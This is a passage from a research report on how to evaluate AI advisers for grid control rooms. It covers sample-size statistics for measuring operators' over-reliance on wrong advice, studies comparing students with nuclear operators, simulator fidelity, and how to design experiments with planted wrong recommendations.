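If operators accept wrong advice with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in eight independent trials is (1 − *p*)⁸. At *p* = 10%, this is 43%, so a perfect result would be unsurprising even at that failure rate. After a perfect result, the usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. For *n* trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

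| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A single failure among the eight would raise the upper bound to 47%.

Testing each operator several times produces more data, but the trials are not independent, since someone who accepts one wrong recommendation is probably more likely to accept the next. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. Eight operators who each face eight wrong recommendations produce 64 trials, which would give a bound below 5% if they were independent. If *r* is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 21 independent trials, and the bound is about 14%. If *r* is 1, so that each person always does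 the same thing, they are equivalent to only eight.

Repeated testing is also slow. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, each operator needs 32 trials to see eight wrong recommendations. At ten minutes per trial, as in the ACAT pilot, that takes more than five hours.

This arithmetic would be easy to misuse on the GridOptions walkthrough, in which eight operators each completed 11 sub-tasks without a failure. Treating these as 88 independent successes would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%, but the sub-tasks were consecutive steps of the same exercise, and an operator who got stuck could ask for help. More importantly, the sub-tasks tested only usability, so they provide no estimate of how often people would accept wrong advice.

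### When the eight are the whole user population

The 31% bound treats the eight operators as a sample from a larger group. In the GridOptions evaluation, they were all of the tool's users, so some results have no sampling error, such as the finding that half of them completed the walkthrough without help.

Testing every operator matters a great deal in a group this small. Suppose the researchers had picked three of the eight operators at random and all three had caught a planted error. If four of the eight would miss the error, a random three would still all catch it 7% of the time, so the researchers could not rule out that possibility at the usual 95% level. They could rule out five operators missing it, because the chance of three catches would then be only 2%. But they actually chose two of their three operators for skill, so they could not draw even this weak conclusion.

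But testing every user on one day doesn't show how they will act on other days. An operator who notices a faulty forecast on a quiet morning may miss it at 4 a.m. during a storm. A TSO cares about thousands of future decisions, and eight observed decisions are a small sample, so something like the 31% bound applies again. That bound may be too optimistic if the test was easier than real work.

The user population also changes. If two of the eight operators are replaced, a quarter of the users will be untested. If TenneT gives the tool to its regional operators, or another TSO adopts it, most of the users will be untested. The original eight would then be a poor sample, and testing more operators like them would not fix this, because they are more experienced than the new users.

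### Finding faults takes fewer people

A study needs far fewer experts when its aim is to find faults. One person who knew how operators talk about the grid was enough to show ACAT's developers that operators find the way it labels equipment awkward. The developers could fix the labels without knowing whether 80% or 95% of operators would be annoyed by them.

If each expert has a probability *q* of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one of *n* experts notices it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

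| Share of experts who would notice the fault | Chance that 1 expert finds it | 3 experts | 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 94% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |

One expert will therefore probably notice glaring faults but miss subtle ones. If an expert finds nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that the tool is sound, for the same reason that eight trials without a failure are weak evidence of a low failure rate.

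A lone expert's objection may also reflect only personal taste, so developers should check each objection against another source. The manual in the ACAT pilot supports the engineer's complaint about cutting off customers. For low voltages, it allowed operators to cut off customers only if a failure would push the voltage below 90% of normal and might cause a collapse. Between 90% and 92%, it required them to act within 15 minutes, but without cutting off customers.

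The kind of expert who reviews a design also matters. Koster's thesis proposed the interface for two-way teaming, including a timeline showing operators how well their plans held up as forecasts changed. Koster evaluated the final design with storyboards and mock-ups in two 60-minute online sessions, one with a TenneT researcher with expertise in control rooms and the other with the lead engineer on the optimisation tool. No active operators took part, and Koster attributes this to staff shortages and the critical nature of their work. The later paper by Koster and colleagues presents a version of the same design and also reports no test with operators.

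The two reviewers did find faults. The researcher thought the panel for managing optimisation reports was confusing and drew attention to a feature with little relevance to decisions. Both liked the timeline, which reminded the engineer of watching rain clouds move on a weather radar. But the engineer questioned how much control the design gave operators, and thought the software should ideally do the whole job alone once someone had set its constraints. Developers and operators could easily disagree about this, and only the developers' side was represented.

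Koster argues that people who build the tools were more useful reviewers than a few operators would have been, because many of the functions in the mock-ups did not exist yet. This is reasonable for judging feasibility, since an operator probably can't tell whether an optimiser could finish in five minutes. The argument is weaker for judging whether operators would understand the interface or want to use it, which developers have misjudged before. In their 2008 report for PNNL, *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, Greitzer and Podmore recall that utilities often described advanced analysis software as "an engineer's dream and operator's nightmare".

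### Getting access to more operators

Researchers can study operators by visiting them at work. Koster's two sessions in the TenneT control room covered the last four hours of one shift, the handover and the first four hours of the next. Koster observed eight operators and talked to four of them, two senior and two regional, without taking anyone off the roster. Several congestion events occurred, so Koster saw real decisions under pressure. But a researcher can't plant a wrong recommendation in a live control room, so this approach can't measure over-reliance.

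Another way is to use time that operators already spend in training. In North America, system operators are certified by NERC, which oversees grid reliability. To keep their credential, they must meet continuing education requirements every three years. At least 30 of the required hours must involve simulation or emergency response training, according to *NERC Certification Exam*, a guide from the training company HSI. Employers therefore already have to release operators for this kind of work.

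PNNL offers certification credit to utilities that send operators to its simulated control room. Fallon describes the sessions as both training and research. The situation awareness scores from four utilities came from such training. PNNL also plans a course in critical thinking, which in one example would last 12 hours. It would begin with a refresher and a simulated exercise without guidance, continue with lessons and further exercises, and end with a case study.

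Greitzer and Podmore had similarly proposed testing software by recording teams of experts and teams of newcomers in a training simulator, with and without a new tool. They argued that a good tool should measurably improve the experts' performance and improve the newcomers' even more. They also pointed out that one widely used simulator had an open interface, so developers could connect their own tools to it.

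More than 2,000 operators a year were training on that simulator in 2008. If 59 of them, or about 3%, had each received one piece of deliberately bad advice and rejected it, the upper bound on the rate of over-reliance would have been just under 5%. No single control room could supply that many people. This suggests that the real shortage is operators' time for research, and that adding a short test to existing training could produce far more data than asking for volunteers.

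Training also creates problems. A course that teaches people to question their assumptions will probably make them better at catching bad advice, so the planted error should come in the opening exercise, before any lessons. If operators work in teams, each team decision counts as one trial, whatever the team's size. Participants need to hear about the error afterwards, or they may leave with a false lesson, but once they know, they may warn colleagues who are due to take the course. The simulated grid may also be unfamiliar to them, as it was to the engineer in the ACAT pilot, who could not draw on years of knowledge about particular lines and substations.

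TSOs can also make better use of the few experts they have. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest bringing the same participants back for each new version of a tool, so that they already know what it can do. This would have helped with ACAT, since the engineer felt he had not used it enough to judge its reliability. But someone who has spent a year helping to improve a tool is no longer a typical user, and may recognise the test scenarios. A TSO with eight users could ask two of them to advise the developers and keep the test scenarios hidden from the other six until the final evaluation.

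## Who can stand in for an operator, and how closely do students match?

If a TSO saves most of its operators for a tool's final evaluation, it needs substitutes for the earlier tests. The human candidates range from retired operators to members of the public. They differ in how much they have of four things that operators use to judge advice:

- **System theory** is the physics of the grid, such as why opening a coupler pushes power onto another line.
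- **Local knowledge** covers one particular grid, such as which wind farm usually produces less than its forecast.
- **Practised routines** are habits of work, such as the order in which an operator checks the displays after an alarm.
- **Habits of responsibility**, such as reluctance to cut off customers, come from having to answer for the result.

| Substitute | System theory | Local knowledge | Practised routines | Habits of responsibility |
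|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired operator | Strong | Strong but ageing | Strong but rusty | Strong |
| Trainer | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Trainee | Moderate | Some | Some | Developing |
| Power engineer | Strong | Varies | Few | For studies, rarely for live switching |
| Operator from another industry | Little | None | Strong, but some do not fit a grid | Strong |
| Engineering student | Moderate | None | None | None |
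| Member of the public | None | None | None | None |

These are rough expectations, and individuals vary. For example, the engineer in the ACAT pilot had real-time operating experience that many power engineers lack.

Which gaps between stand-ins and operators matter depends on the test. Suppose a tool recommends opening a coupler, and the tester has planted an error in its advice. If the error is an overload visible on the grid diagram, an engineering student with an hour of training could catch it. If the plan relies on a wind farm that rarely meets its forecast, the student has no way to know, but a retired operator might. If the plan leaves a hospital dependent on one line to save redispatch costs, a power engineer might find the risk acceptable on paper, while someone who has had to explain a blackout might not.

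Experience can also mislead. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* that a red light means an open valve in a commercial nuclear plant but a closed one in a military plant. A former naval operator could therefore make a mistake that a student without that habit would avoid. Retired grid operators may remember a network from before most of its solar parks were connected, and trainers may recognise a test scenario because they wrote a similar one.

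### Why the direct comparisons come from nuclear power

Researchers have compared students directly with experts in nuclear control rooms, but no similar comparison seems to exist for grid control rooms. The US began to require simulators for training and examining nuclear operators after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, so the industry has long experience with simulated control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must also judge whether new control room designs are safe, and safety analysts need human error rates to estimate accident risk. Both need data from more people than the industry can release from shift.

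The NRC first considered full-size training simulators, but they were usually busy and needed trained staff to run. In 2012 it bought two copies of a generic simulator that runs on ordinary computers. It kept one and placed the other at the University of Central Florida, where researchers could recruit students.

Nuclear and grid operators both work shifts, monitor walls of displays and face rare but serious emergencies. However, nuclear operators follow detailed written procedures in an emergency, while grid operators rely more on judgement. Procedures supply much of the knowledge that students lack, so the nuclear studies probably overstate how well students can stand in for grid operators.

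### "Equal but different"

The NRC's student experiments follow a principle called "equal but different". The researchers simplify the task so that a novice should experience the same kind and level of mental load as an expert doing the real one.

Hughes and colleagues removed controls from the simulated panels so that students had fewer to search through. A researcher played the senior operator and read out each step of a procedure. Another played a second operator, so that the student worked in a crew of normal size. The student repeated each instruction back before carrying it out, as real crews do. There were three kinds of step:

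- In a checking step, the student looks once at an instrument, for example to verify that a valve is open.
- In a detection step, the student watches a gauge and reports when it reaches a certain level.
- In a response step, the student finds a control and operates it, for example to shut a valve.

These three kinds of step need only practised skill or the ability to follow a rule. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out work that requires deeper knowledge of the plant. The steps don't include working out what is wrong or deciding what to do about it, though both are on a standard list of operators' main tasks. This is a serious omission for testing AI advice, because an operator does both when weighing up a recommendation.

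The argument for the principle is that operators and students share the same basic limits of attention and memory. If a display makes students miss a slowly rising gauge, it will probably make some operators miss it too. The NRC plans to use students to find out where people make errors and which measures detect the difficulty, and then to repeat the important tests with operators.

The main weakness is that two people can report the same load for different reasons. A student may struggle to find a valve, while an operator finds it at once but has to think hard about what closing it will do. Larger labels would help the student a lot but barely help the operator. The comparison can also become circular if researchers adjust a task until students' ratings match those of experts, because the match then shows only that the adjustment worked.

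### The NRC reanalysis

In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) reanalysed three earlier studies to check whether the principle had worked. In two of them, 71 students (average age 20) and 18 experts (average age 46) used the same touchscreen simulator. In the third, 30 experts (average age 55) used a full-size simulator with physical dials and switches.

The experts were former operators of commercial or naval reactors, recruited from among NRC staff and trainees (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023, *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*). The reanalysis therefore compared two kinds of substitute for working operators.

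It is also unclear whether the two touchscreen groups did the same amount of work. Lin and colleagues describe a 12-step scenario for both groups, with four steps of each kind, but the NRC's report on the expert sessions gives 24 steps for each person. The experts on the full-size simulator completed a full emergency procedure for a loss of power, which had 30 or 39 steps depending on their role.

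Lin and colleagues sorted the NASA-TLX workload ratings into low (below 38), medium (38 to 60) and high (above 60). They then used a chi-square test to check whether the students' ratings were spread in the same proportions as the experts'. For mental demand, the published counts cover 69 of the students:

| Mental demand | Experts | Students expected at the experts' proportions | Students observed |
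|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 (61%) | 42.2 | 33 (48%) |
| Medium | 4 (22%) | 15.3 | 20 (29%) |
| High | 3 (17%) | 11.5 | 16 (23%) |

For each row, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides the result by the expected number. These values add up to 1.99 + 1.42 + 1.76 = 5.17. The total would have to exceed 5.99 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the difference narrowly misses that threshold, even though the students reported low mental demand noticeably less often. Overall workload, effort, frustration and self-rated performance also showed no significant difference. Lin and colleagues left physical demand and time pressure out of this test because of how the ratings were distributed.

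On the touchscreen simulator, the student and expert averages did not differ significantly for overall workload or any of the six NASA-TLX ratings, though the experts generally reported less workload. The averages also did not differ significantly for heart rate variability, brain waves, brain oxygen levels or the speed of blood flow to the brain.

The exceptions came from another questionnaire, which asked about particular mental resources. The experts reported significantly less demand than the students did from judging positions, quantities and time. An operator does all three when reading gauges, so these results are evidence against the claim that both groups had the same kind of load.

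The simulator seems to have mattered more than expertise. Overall workload was high for 12 of the 30 experts on the full-size simulator but for only 1 of the 18 on touchscreens. Other differences may have contributed, since the two groups followed different procedures and only the touchscreen group rated their workload after each kind of task.

### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

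Lin and colleagues concluded that the students experienced the same type of workload as experts, at a comparable level. Their tests can't establish this. A significance test assesses whether the data would be surprising if the groups were identical. If the data would not be surprising, the groups may be identical, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference.

Suppose workload ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, close to what the NRC found for experts' frustration ratings. With 71 students and 18 experts, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 20 × √(1/71 + 1/18), or about 5.3 points. The averages would have to differ by more than about 10.5 points to be significantly different, so a study could report that students match experts even if the students rated the workload 8 points higher on average.

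To show that two groups match, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then test whether they can rule out a true difference as large as the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, they can if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

With the numbers above, the interval extends about 8.8 points on either side of the observed difference. If the margin is 10 points and students score 4 points higher, the interval runs from −4.8 to 12.8. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also extends past 10, so the study was too small to tell whether the groups are equivalent. Only an observed difference of about 1 point or less would show equivalence.

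When experts are scarce, it is hard to prove that students are good enough substitutes, and testing more students barely helps. If two groups are truly identical, researchers need about 69 people in each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points. With only 18 experts, the smallest margin that gives the same chance is about 14 points, even with an unlimited number of students.

Showing that students match operators on safe use would be even harder. Suppose students and operators both accept 30% of wrong recommendations, and each person makes one decision. To have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within 10 percentage points of each other, researchers would need about 360 students and 360 operators. Having each person make several decisions would only partly reduce these numbers.

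The margin should depend on what the test is for. If developers hope a new display will cut workload by 10 points, a margin of 10 would be useless, because the choice of participants could change workload scores as much as the display does. A margin of 5 would be more sensible but require about 274 people in each group.

Developers can often use students even if their scores differ from operators' scores. To choose between two displays, for example, they need both groups to do better with the same one. The NRC studies offer some support for this weaker kind of match. Detection was the hardest kind of step for students, and also for former operators on the digital simulator. This did not hold for one of the two operator roles on the full-size simulator, but only one of that role's 39 steps was a detection step.

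### The Rancor microworld

A more informative comparison used Rancor, a simulator of a simplified nuclear plant that runs on a laptop. Rancor is a microworld, which means it keeps the main dynamics of the real system but people can learn it in hours. One person controls the whole plant from a screen with an alarm panel, a diagram of the pipes and pumps, and buttons and sliders.

Ulrich (2022) explains in *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* that researchers designed the reactor simulator to be easy enough for psychology students but hard enough that experts would still differ from one another. In the first experiments, operators from steam and nuclear plants and students trained for an hour, then repeatedly brought the reactor from shutdown to full operation, dealing with unexpected shutdowns on the way. The experts did better at first, but the results for workload, attention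 and situation awareness were less clear.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University in South Korea then ran a larger experiment, partly to supply data for HUNTER, a software model of an operator. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) compares 20 professionals with 20 students. The professionals worked shifts at Korean nuclear plants or taught at the training centre, and all but one held a current licence. The students were in their last undergraduate year or in graduate school and had taken courses in reactor theory, reactor control and simulator operation, so their background was much closer to an operator's than that of typical campus volunteers.

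The students had about three hours of training and the operators about two. Each person then ran six scenarios with paper procedures. Three were normal operations, such as starting the reactor, and three were faults, such as a failed pump or a ruptured steam generator tube. The researchers counted an error whenever someone departed from the procedure.

| Measure | Operators | Students | *p*-value |
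|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (Modified Cooper-Harper, 1–10) | 3.12 | 4.15 | 0.001 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 20.2 | 18.2 | 0.027 |
| Errors per task | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.046 |
| Seconds per task | 4.79 | 5.15 | 0.148 |
| Control actions per task | 0.355 | 0.362 | 0.727 |

The students found the work harder, felt less aware of the situation and made 1.5 times as many errors, but they clicked about as often and almost as fast. Park and colleagues reasonably suggest that experience affects thinking much more than it affects basic abilities such as noticing an alarm or switching on a pump.

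The difference in errors is weak evidence on its own. Park and colleagues tested 11 measures, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.005. Only the workload result meets that threshold. The difference in errors is also small in absolute terms, at three extra errors per 1,000 tasks.

Averages also hide how differently the two groups responded to faults. The operators nearly doubled their pace, from 6.2 seconds per task in normal operations to about 3.4 in fault scenarios, while the students sped up only slightly, from 5.6 seconds to about 4.7. A test of routine work alone would have made the operators look slow, although they were much faster than the students during faults.

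Eye-tracking glasses recorded where people looked. During normal operations, the operators concentrated on the reactor core temperature, while the students also spent a lot of time looking at the control rods and power controls. Park and colleagues think the operators knew which information they needed and the students were still searching for it. A developer who rearranged a display to put information where students look might be moving it away from where operators expect it.

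### A measure can predict errors in one group only

The most important result for anyone testing with students is that workload and self-rated situation awareness were more closely related to errors among students than among operators. Workload and errors had a correlation of 0.49 among students, so those who found a scenario harder also tended to make more errors. Among operators, the correlation was only 0.17, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that workload goes along with about 24% of the variation in errors for students and 3% for operators. Self-rated situation awareness had a correlation with errors of −0.36 among students and 0.03 among operators.

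Suppose a new display lowers students' workload from 4.2 to 3.2. A developer could reasonably expect students to make fewer errors with it. But operators may make just as many errors as before, even if their workload falls by the same amount. Developers who test only students could therefore measure the drop in workload correctly and still be wrong about safety.

Park and colleagues infer that the students were under enough pressure to harm their performance but the operators were not. If so, workload might also predict operators' errors in a difficult enough emergency. But other explanations are possible. The operators made so few errors that there was little variation for any measure to predict. The Modified Cooper-Harper scale also asks people to consider their errors when they rate their workload, so ratings and errors will be somewhat correlated for anyone who notices their own mistakes.

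The difference between 0.49 and 0.17 is also less certain than it looks. Each group's correlation seems to rest on 120 runs, six from each person. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if all the runs were independent, but about 29% of the time if each person's six runs were so alike that they counted as one. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. The evidence is strong enough to justify checking for the problem in any new test, but not to assume that workload never predicts operators' errors.

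### How students improve with practice

Three hours of training may be too little for a fair comparison. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students’ Learning Effects*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) had 16 nuclear engineering students use Rancor in four sessions about two weeks apart, with four scenarios in each. They compared the students' results with those of the 20 operators from the earlier experiment.

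| Measure | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 23.6 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Seconds per task | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Workload | 2.89 | 2.81 | 2.94 | 2.67 | 3.12 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 28.9 | 30.3 | 29.2 | 33.6 | 20.2 |

The students' error rate started at four times the operators' rate and ended only slightly above it. Even in the last session, students took about a third longer per task than operators. Most of the improvement in accuracy came by the third session, so researchers who test students after a single session may be measuring mainly the students' unfamiliarity with the simulator.

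Yang and colleagues report that the students' error rate was not significantly different from the operators' from the second session onwards. But the students still made twice as many errors in that session, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that they matched the operators.

The comparison also favours the students. They had practised for weeks, while the operators had used Rancor in only one session and would probably have improved too. Each student completed 16 runs but there were only ten scenarios, so at least six of those runs repeated an earlier scenario. Some of the improvement may have come from remembering them. Practice in Rancor also teaches people about Rancor, but doesn't give them the years of experience that help an operator recognise an unusual fault in a real plant.

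The students rated their own situation awareness far higher than the operators rated theirs, and the students' ratings rose further with practice. Yang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. In the earlier experiment, however, students rated their awareness lower than operators did. Those students also reported a significantly higher workload than the operators, while students in the later experiment reported a slightly lower one.

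The two student groups came from the same university department and used the same simulator, yet the second group's first-session error rate was 2.6 times that of the first. This difference is larger than the 1.5-fold gap between students and operators in the first experiment. Differences in training or scenarios may explain it, but the result shows that one group of students is a poor guide to students in general. If a developer finds that students match operators, the finding covers only the group, amount of practice and simulator tested.

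Experts' scores also varied between simulators. *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the 20 operators who used Rancor with 16 other experts who used a more complicated simulator. The second group made more errors and took longer over each task. Average workload was almost the same because the second group's workload was lower in normal operations (2.25 against 3.20) but higher during faults (4.00 against 3.03).

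Even an error rate may therefore be a poor guide to real work. Ulrich reports that people made significantly more errors in Rancor than crews had made in full-size simulators, and that a larger share of those errors were wrong actions rather than missed steps. One possible reason is that crew members can catch each other's mistakes, while a person using Rancor works alone.

### Students as fault-finders

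Students are more dependable when the aim is to find problems with a display. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory were developing controls to divert steam from a nuclear plant to a nearby factory, such as one that makes hydrogen. Ulrich reports that students and licensed operators who tried the same scenarios found similar kinds of usability problems. The developers could then fix these problems before bringing operators back for more realistic trials.

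Gideon, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Early-Stage Usability Testing of Thermal Power Dispatch Simulator Using Novice Operators*, tested a later version with 12 students, who thought aloud as they worked. In the first session, 11 of the 12 complained about small text. One of several more serious problems was that the display did not make it obvious when automatic control was on, so some students forgot and started carrying out steps the system was already performing. An operator in a hurry could plausibly make the same mistake.

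Twelve students will almost certainly expose a fault that 30% of students would notice, but adding more students won't expose a fault that only an operator could recognise. For example, few students would have known that ACAT was too quick to recommend cutting off customers, or that operators know substations by name.

Students may also report faults that operators would not. In the steam study, they called four control panels clutter because none of the tasks used them, but operators might need those panels in other situations. Students also confused abbreviations such as FCV and LCV. Gideon and colleagues did not know whether experienced operators would, and recommended checking the findings with experts before changing the design.

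The same study shows how simplifying a procedure can remove responsibility from a test. The researchers cut the section on precautions and operating limits because they did not expect students to understand it. Instead, each student read aloud a statement that they had read and understood all the precautions. This was harmless in a study of text size and layout, but that version could not test whether people would notice an instruction that broke a limit.

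### None of these comparisons involved AI advice

None of these comparisons between students and experts included recommendations from an AI system, so they can't show whether the two groups would accept wrong advice equally often. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues have since used the NRC facility to compare automation that waits for a person's approval with automation that goes ahead unless the person objects. They found that more automation did not consistently reduce workload. Their experiments varied the automation, the workload and the kind of task, but did not compare students with operators.

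Applying the Rancor results to AI advice is especially risky because researchers defined an error as a departure from the procedure, which made the procedure correct by definition. Once participants had identified the fault, they could do well by following each step exactly as written. Someone who followed an AI's recommendations the same way in a test with planted errors would accept every wrong one.

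## How is a simulator experiment built for people who are not operators?

A test of AI advice has to include some wrong recommendations, and the simulated grid has to contain the evidence against them. The nuclear studies with students did not include such recommendations. The researchers also have to decide how realistic to make the simulator. The more realistic it is, the more student participants have to learn.

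### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator resembles the real setting. Physical fidelity covers appearance and feel, such as the size of the screens and the noise in the room. Functional fidelity covers behaviour, such as whether the loading on a line rises by the right amount when a neighbouring line fails, and whether the surrounding software works as it does on shift. Psychological fidelity covers thinking and pressure. Participants should have to weigh the same kinds of evidence as an operator, in as little time, and have some reason to care about the result.

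A simulator can have high fidelity of one kind and low fidelity of another. A perfect copy of a control room has little psychological fidelity if participants know that every ten-minute trial contains exactly one failure, since operators on a real shift can go hours without knowing whether anything will go wrong. A laptop that shows an hour of normal grid operation before the first problem may be psychologically closer to a real shift.

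| Question for the test | Fidelity it depends on most |
|---|---|
| Can an operator see the alert from across the room? | Physical |
| Does the recommended action relieve the congestion? | Functional |
| Does the tool fit the software and procedures already in use? | Functional, including the other tools |
| Do people accept wrong advice? | Psychological, with enough functional fidelity for the displays to expose the error |
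| Do colleagues catch each other's mistakes? | All three |

Testers can easily leave out the other tools that operators use, and a simulator that shows only the new tool will tend to make it look less demanding than it is. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a Dutch simulation of automatic train operation in which the workload of traffic and network controllers went up because the new information did not fit the functions and procedures of their existing traffic management system. A test that showed only the new information would have missed this. Grid control rooms have the same problem. Koster describes operators cross-checking many separate systems by hand.

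Papers on AI for the grid often use "high-fidelity" in a narrower sense. For example, *MARL2Grid-TR*, a benchmark for teams of learning agents, applies the term to RTE's simulation platform. The agents are programs, so the term can only describe how the simulated grid behaves, not whether a person at the controls would think like an operator.

### Simulators for the grid

Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator for training AI agents, runs on an ordinary computer. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes the model behind this kind of training. At each time step *t*, an agent receives an observation of the grid's state *s*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ. The grid then moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward *r*ₜ that depends on the state and the action.

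An experimenter can put a person in this loop. The AI proposes *a*ₜ, the participant decides whether it goes ahead, and the experimenter scores the resulting state of the grid. The simulated grid does not change until it receives an action, so the experimenter has to add a clock.

Grid2Op also needs a display that people can use. The French research institute IRT SystemX built one called InteractiveAI with RTE, the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, according to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025). InteractiveAI has a live view of the grid, a history of events, notifications about risks, and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt. The code is open, so an experimenter can replace a good suggestion with a bad one.

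A dispatcher training simulator (dispatcher is another word for operator) usually combines a TSO's own control software with a model of its grid. Trainees and retired operators can start work on it almost at once because they already know the names and displays, but a student would need weeks to learn them. The TSO may also refuse to let outsiders see a detailed model of its grid.

A replica room adds the furniture and space for a crew. The ACAT pilot took place in PNNL's Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center, which has 16 consoles at three desks and a video wall 12 metres wide and 3 metres high, according to Wenskovitch and colleagues. But the pilot ran a standard test grid, and its single participant did three jobs at once: running the transmission grid, balancing generation against demand, and overseeing the reliability of the whole system. With only one participant, the study could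 not show how a crew would have handled ACAT's advice.

| Simulator | Physical fidelity | Functional fidelity | Time for a student to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2Op with InteractiveAI | Low | Realistic power flows, simplified switching | Hours |
| Dispatcher training simulator | Medium to high | High, with the TSO's own software and grid | Weeks |
| Replica room | High | Depends on the software in the room | Depends on the software in the room |

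NREL's *Control Room of the Future* describes a larger simulator, at a US laboratory, that covers the entire grid of western North America, including extreme events and the grid's dependence on natural gas. That scale helps in checking whether a recommendation would work, but it adds little to a test of whether students notice a bad recommendation, and it gives them far more to learn.

### The AI4REALNET protocol

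AI4REALNET, the European research project that produced the AINETUS components, has the most developed public plan for testing with Grid2Op and InteractiveAI. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, which cover railways and air traffic as well as power grids. The results are to come from two validation campaigns, according to the project's *Evaluation and test protocols*.

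The protocol uses "perturbation agents" to simulate failures and cyberattacks, and the researchers measure how well the system recovers. They also assess people's workload, trust and user experience through InteractiveAI, but none of these three measures shows whether people catch wrong advice.

Having 62 indicators also makes false positives likely. Comparing two identical versions of a tool on all 62 at the 5% level would produce about three significant differences on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing one main measure before the campaign starts and treating results on the others as hypotheses to test later.

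The campaigns have produced little public evidence about people so far. In May 2026, the deliverables and publications listed in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* included no report on either campaign, and the only title about an evaluation with users was the GridOptions study. The CORDIS summary does not describe the campaigns' participants or give their number. Results may still appear, because the project runs until March 2027 and its partners planned to connect the software components at RTE only in April 2026, according to LF Energy.

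### The decision and the grid

Suppose a developer has built a congestion adviser, a tool that recommends one remedial action at a time, and wants to know whether a new display helps people catch the tool's mistakes. The old display shows the recommended action and the line loadings it should produce. The new display also lists the assumptions behind the recommendation, such as the wind output and the lines in service. The developer hopes the new display will cut the share of wrong recommendations people accept from 40% to 20%. Operators are not available, so the participants are engineering students.

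The researchers first choose a single decision to study. For example, wind power is flowing towards a city, and the loss of one line would overload another. The adviser recommends an action, and the student either accepts it or picks an alternative from a list of six, which includes redispatch and doing nothing. The decision takes a minute or two, and the simulator can check the result. But the adviser points out the problem and the list contains the possible remedies, so the test leaves out two hard parts of an operator's job, noticing a problem and thinking of a solution. It also provides little evidence about tools like GridOptions, which present many strategies to compare.

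Next, the researchers simplify the grid. *grid2op-scenario* reports that AI4REALNET's basic Grid2Op grid has 36 substations. The simulator can calculate flows on the whole grid while students see and control only five substations. The researchers should name these substations, since ACAT's equipment numbers caused trouble even for an expert. The smaller grid leaves out local knowledge, which no student has anyway, and problems that begin far from the congested line.

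In the simulator, participants click on an action instead of doing the work of carrying it out. Koster and colleagues describe how operators give switching instructions by telephone and organise a plan with people in the control room, at substations and in other companies. These calls take time and add workload, but they are also a safeguard, because the person at the other end may object to an instruction that makes no sense. An experiment without the calls may overstate how often a bad recommendation would reach the grid, even if it measures one person's judgement correctly.

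### Procedures and training

Students need a short written procedure to replace some of the knowledge that operators have. One page can cover the main rules, which are to keep every line within its limit after any single failure, to try switching first and then redispatch, and to cut off customers only if nothing else works. The procedure should also give the time each action needs.

The researchers can explain every display during training and leave the students to decide when to look at each one. The procedure should not include instructions for checking the adviser. If students were told to compare the forecast with the live wind output every time, the experiment would mostly measure whether they follow instructions. They still need to be taught what the wind display means, because otherwise the results would mostly reflect their lack of knowledge.

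Training should continue until each student reaches a set standard, because some will not have learned the task after a fixed two hours. Before they meet the adviser, students could judge ten plans from an imaginary colleague, five safe and five unsafe, with no time limit. The pass mark is nine. A student who guessed would have about a 1% chance of passing (11 in 1,024), compared with about 5% if the pass mark were eight.

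A student who meets the passing standard and later accepts a similar unsafe plan from the adviser probably could have caught it but did not check carefully enough. Without the standard, the researchers could not tell whether the student had checked too little or was confused. However, students who have just practised finding faults may be more alert than an operator halfway through a night shift. The researchers should also report how many students failed, because excluding them leaves a group that is more capable than students in general. Even students who pass are still learning. In the Rancor experiments, students' error rates kept falling for several sessions.

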